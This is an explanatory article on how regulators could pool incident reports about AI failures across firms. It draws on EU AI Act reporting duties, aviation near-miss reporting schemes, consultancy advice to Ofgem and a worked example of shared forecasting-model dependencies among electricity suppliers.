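The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, which pass the reports on to the European Commission. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

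These rules would cover few of the events that pooling reports is meant to reveal. The high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that acts as a safety component in the supply of electricity, but not trading models. A demand forecasting model may not count as a safety component. "Irreversible" is also a strict requirement. The data centres that left the Virginia grid in July 2026 were back within half an hour, so a similar event in Europe would probably not qualify even if AI had caused it. The rules also do not require anyone to report near misses.

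The timetable is also uncertain. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and electricity supply. On that timetable, there would be no useful set of pooled reports before 2028.

Under a separate duty, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. These reports could be more useful for finding shared failures, because a developer can see problems across all its customers. But the developer may not know what those customers use the model for, and a small error in bills would again fall below the reporting threshold.

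### What airlines learned to share

American aviation has the longest experience of pooling reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the danger.

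The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing anything, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. NASA has since received more than a million reports. Having an organisation without enforcement powers collect the reports was a good way to address under-reporting, and financial and energy regulators could do the same.

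Since 2007, airlines have also pooled data from flight recorders, so less depends on whether people are willing to report problems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines the data for a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines, and each airline can compare itself with the average. An early study of cockpit warnings about high ground in northern California led to changes in how aircraft approached the area. An airline that saw only its own few warnings might have blamed its crews, but the same warnings at several airlines suggested that the route was the cause.

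Pooled data can still go unused. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The data had been available before the collision, but nobody had set a threshold that required someone to act on it.

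These schemes deal mostly with pilots, controllers and conventional equipment. Some of their methods should work for AI, such as separating reports from punishment and giving firms a useful comparison in return for reporting. Measurement will be harder for AI because firms first have to agree on what counts as a wrong answer from a model, whereas the distance between two aircraft is the same whichever airline reports it.

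### Competing advice to Ofgem

Ofgem's consultation on AI assurance, which closed on 12 August 2026, drew different views on how much a regulator should build. Frontier Economics accept that Ofgem has a role no firm can perform in spotting patterns from shared models, data or suppliers, and harms that fall on the same customers at several firms. They want it to do this through its existing supervision, incident information and suitable channels for firms and auditors. They oppose a new assurance regime until the evidence warrants one, partly because unclear or heavy rules could delay AI tools that help customers. Frontier Economics work with companies considering how to deploy AI, which may make them more alert to the drawbacks of regulation.

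Oxera, another economics consultancy, puts more emphasis on testing. It calls for robust system-level testing and for continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits. It also proposes an additionality test, under which rules for the energy sector would cover only risks specific to energy markets and would not duplicate existing economy-wide rules.

In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a post for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) recommends that authorities map dependencies on AI across the whole financial system, monitor AI-driven trading strategies more closely and plan for outages that hit many firms together. Adrian expects that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information.

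All three agree that someone needs to look across firms, and differ mainly on what should happen before there is proof of harm. A weakness of Frontier Economics' condition is that it requires some evidence that existing channels can't supply. No rule makes an electricity supplier report four wrong bills among 200 customers, so a lack of reports is not evidence that the problem doesn't exist. Existing cyber rules for energy have a similar gap. They apply only to the most critical operators, with thresholds set nearly a decade ago, according to Ofgem's *Futureproofing cyber regulation*.

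Frontier Economics' proposals also depend on pooled information. One is that a firm should review its AI system when other firms using the same provider have a common failure. The firm can do that only if somebody tells it about the failure.

The concern about cost is reasonable, though, and a regulator can test for a gap without building a permanent regime. Suppose Ofgem wanted to know how many of 200 small firms use the same model. If it asked 40 of them at random and 12 did, it could estimate the share at 30 per cent, give or take about 13 points. That is precise enough to tell a minor dependency from a major one, and the other 160 firms would have no form to fill in. Oxera's additionality test could help keep the questions short. Ofgem would not need to ask about data protection, because another regulator already covers it, but it would need to ask which forecasting models energy suppliers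 use, because nobody else counts how many share one.

Somebody also has to analyse the answers. An independent review of Ofgem's skills recommended that it recruit more specialists, especially in data, digital technology and engineering, and Ofgem welcomed that advice in November. Ofgem is going ahead with a pilot, described in its *AI technical sandbox*, in which firms can test AI. The pilot could be a convenient place to try a common record with a few volunteers.

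Ofgem planned to publish the outcome of its consultation in autumn 2026, but its announcements up to early November did not include it. If Ofgem finds a strong case for guidance, it intends to consult on the details in early 2027. The consultation proposed no new legal requirements, so even a favourable decision would not by itself oblige firms to report anything.

### When advice makes firms more alike

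A regulator that finds a dangerous dependency can make matters worse by telling every firm to respond in the same way. Adrian warns against policies that favour a small set of approved AI providers or push firms towards the same choices. An official list of safe models would appeal to small firms because it would save them the cost of checking models themselves, but those models could soon become the sector's largest shared dependency. Regulators can avoid some of this by writing guidance that states the result a firm must achieve, such as working for two days without its main model, and lets the firm choose the method.

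Private warnings can have the same effect. In the example of six electricity suppliers, the regulator knows that suppliers 1 and 2 would overload model B if model A failed. If it warns both at once, both may choose model C, which normally forecasts only 500 MW and would have to forecast 5,500 MW if model A failed. The regulator would do better to warn supplier 2 alone and wait for its answer. If supplier 2 moves its fallback to model C, a failure of model A would leave model B with 5,500 MW, below the 6,000 MW limit, and supplier 1 would not need to change.
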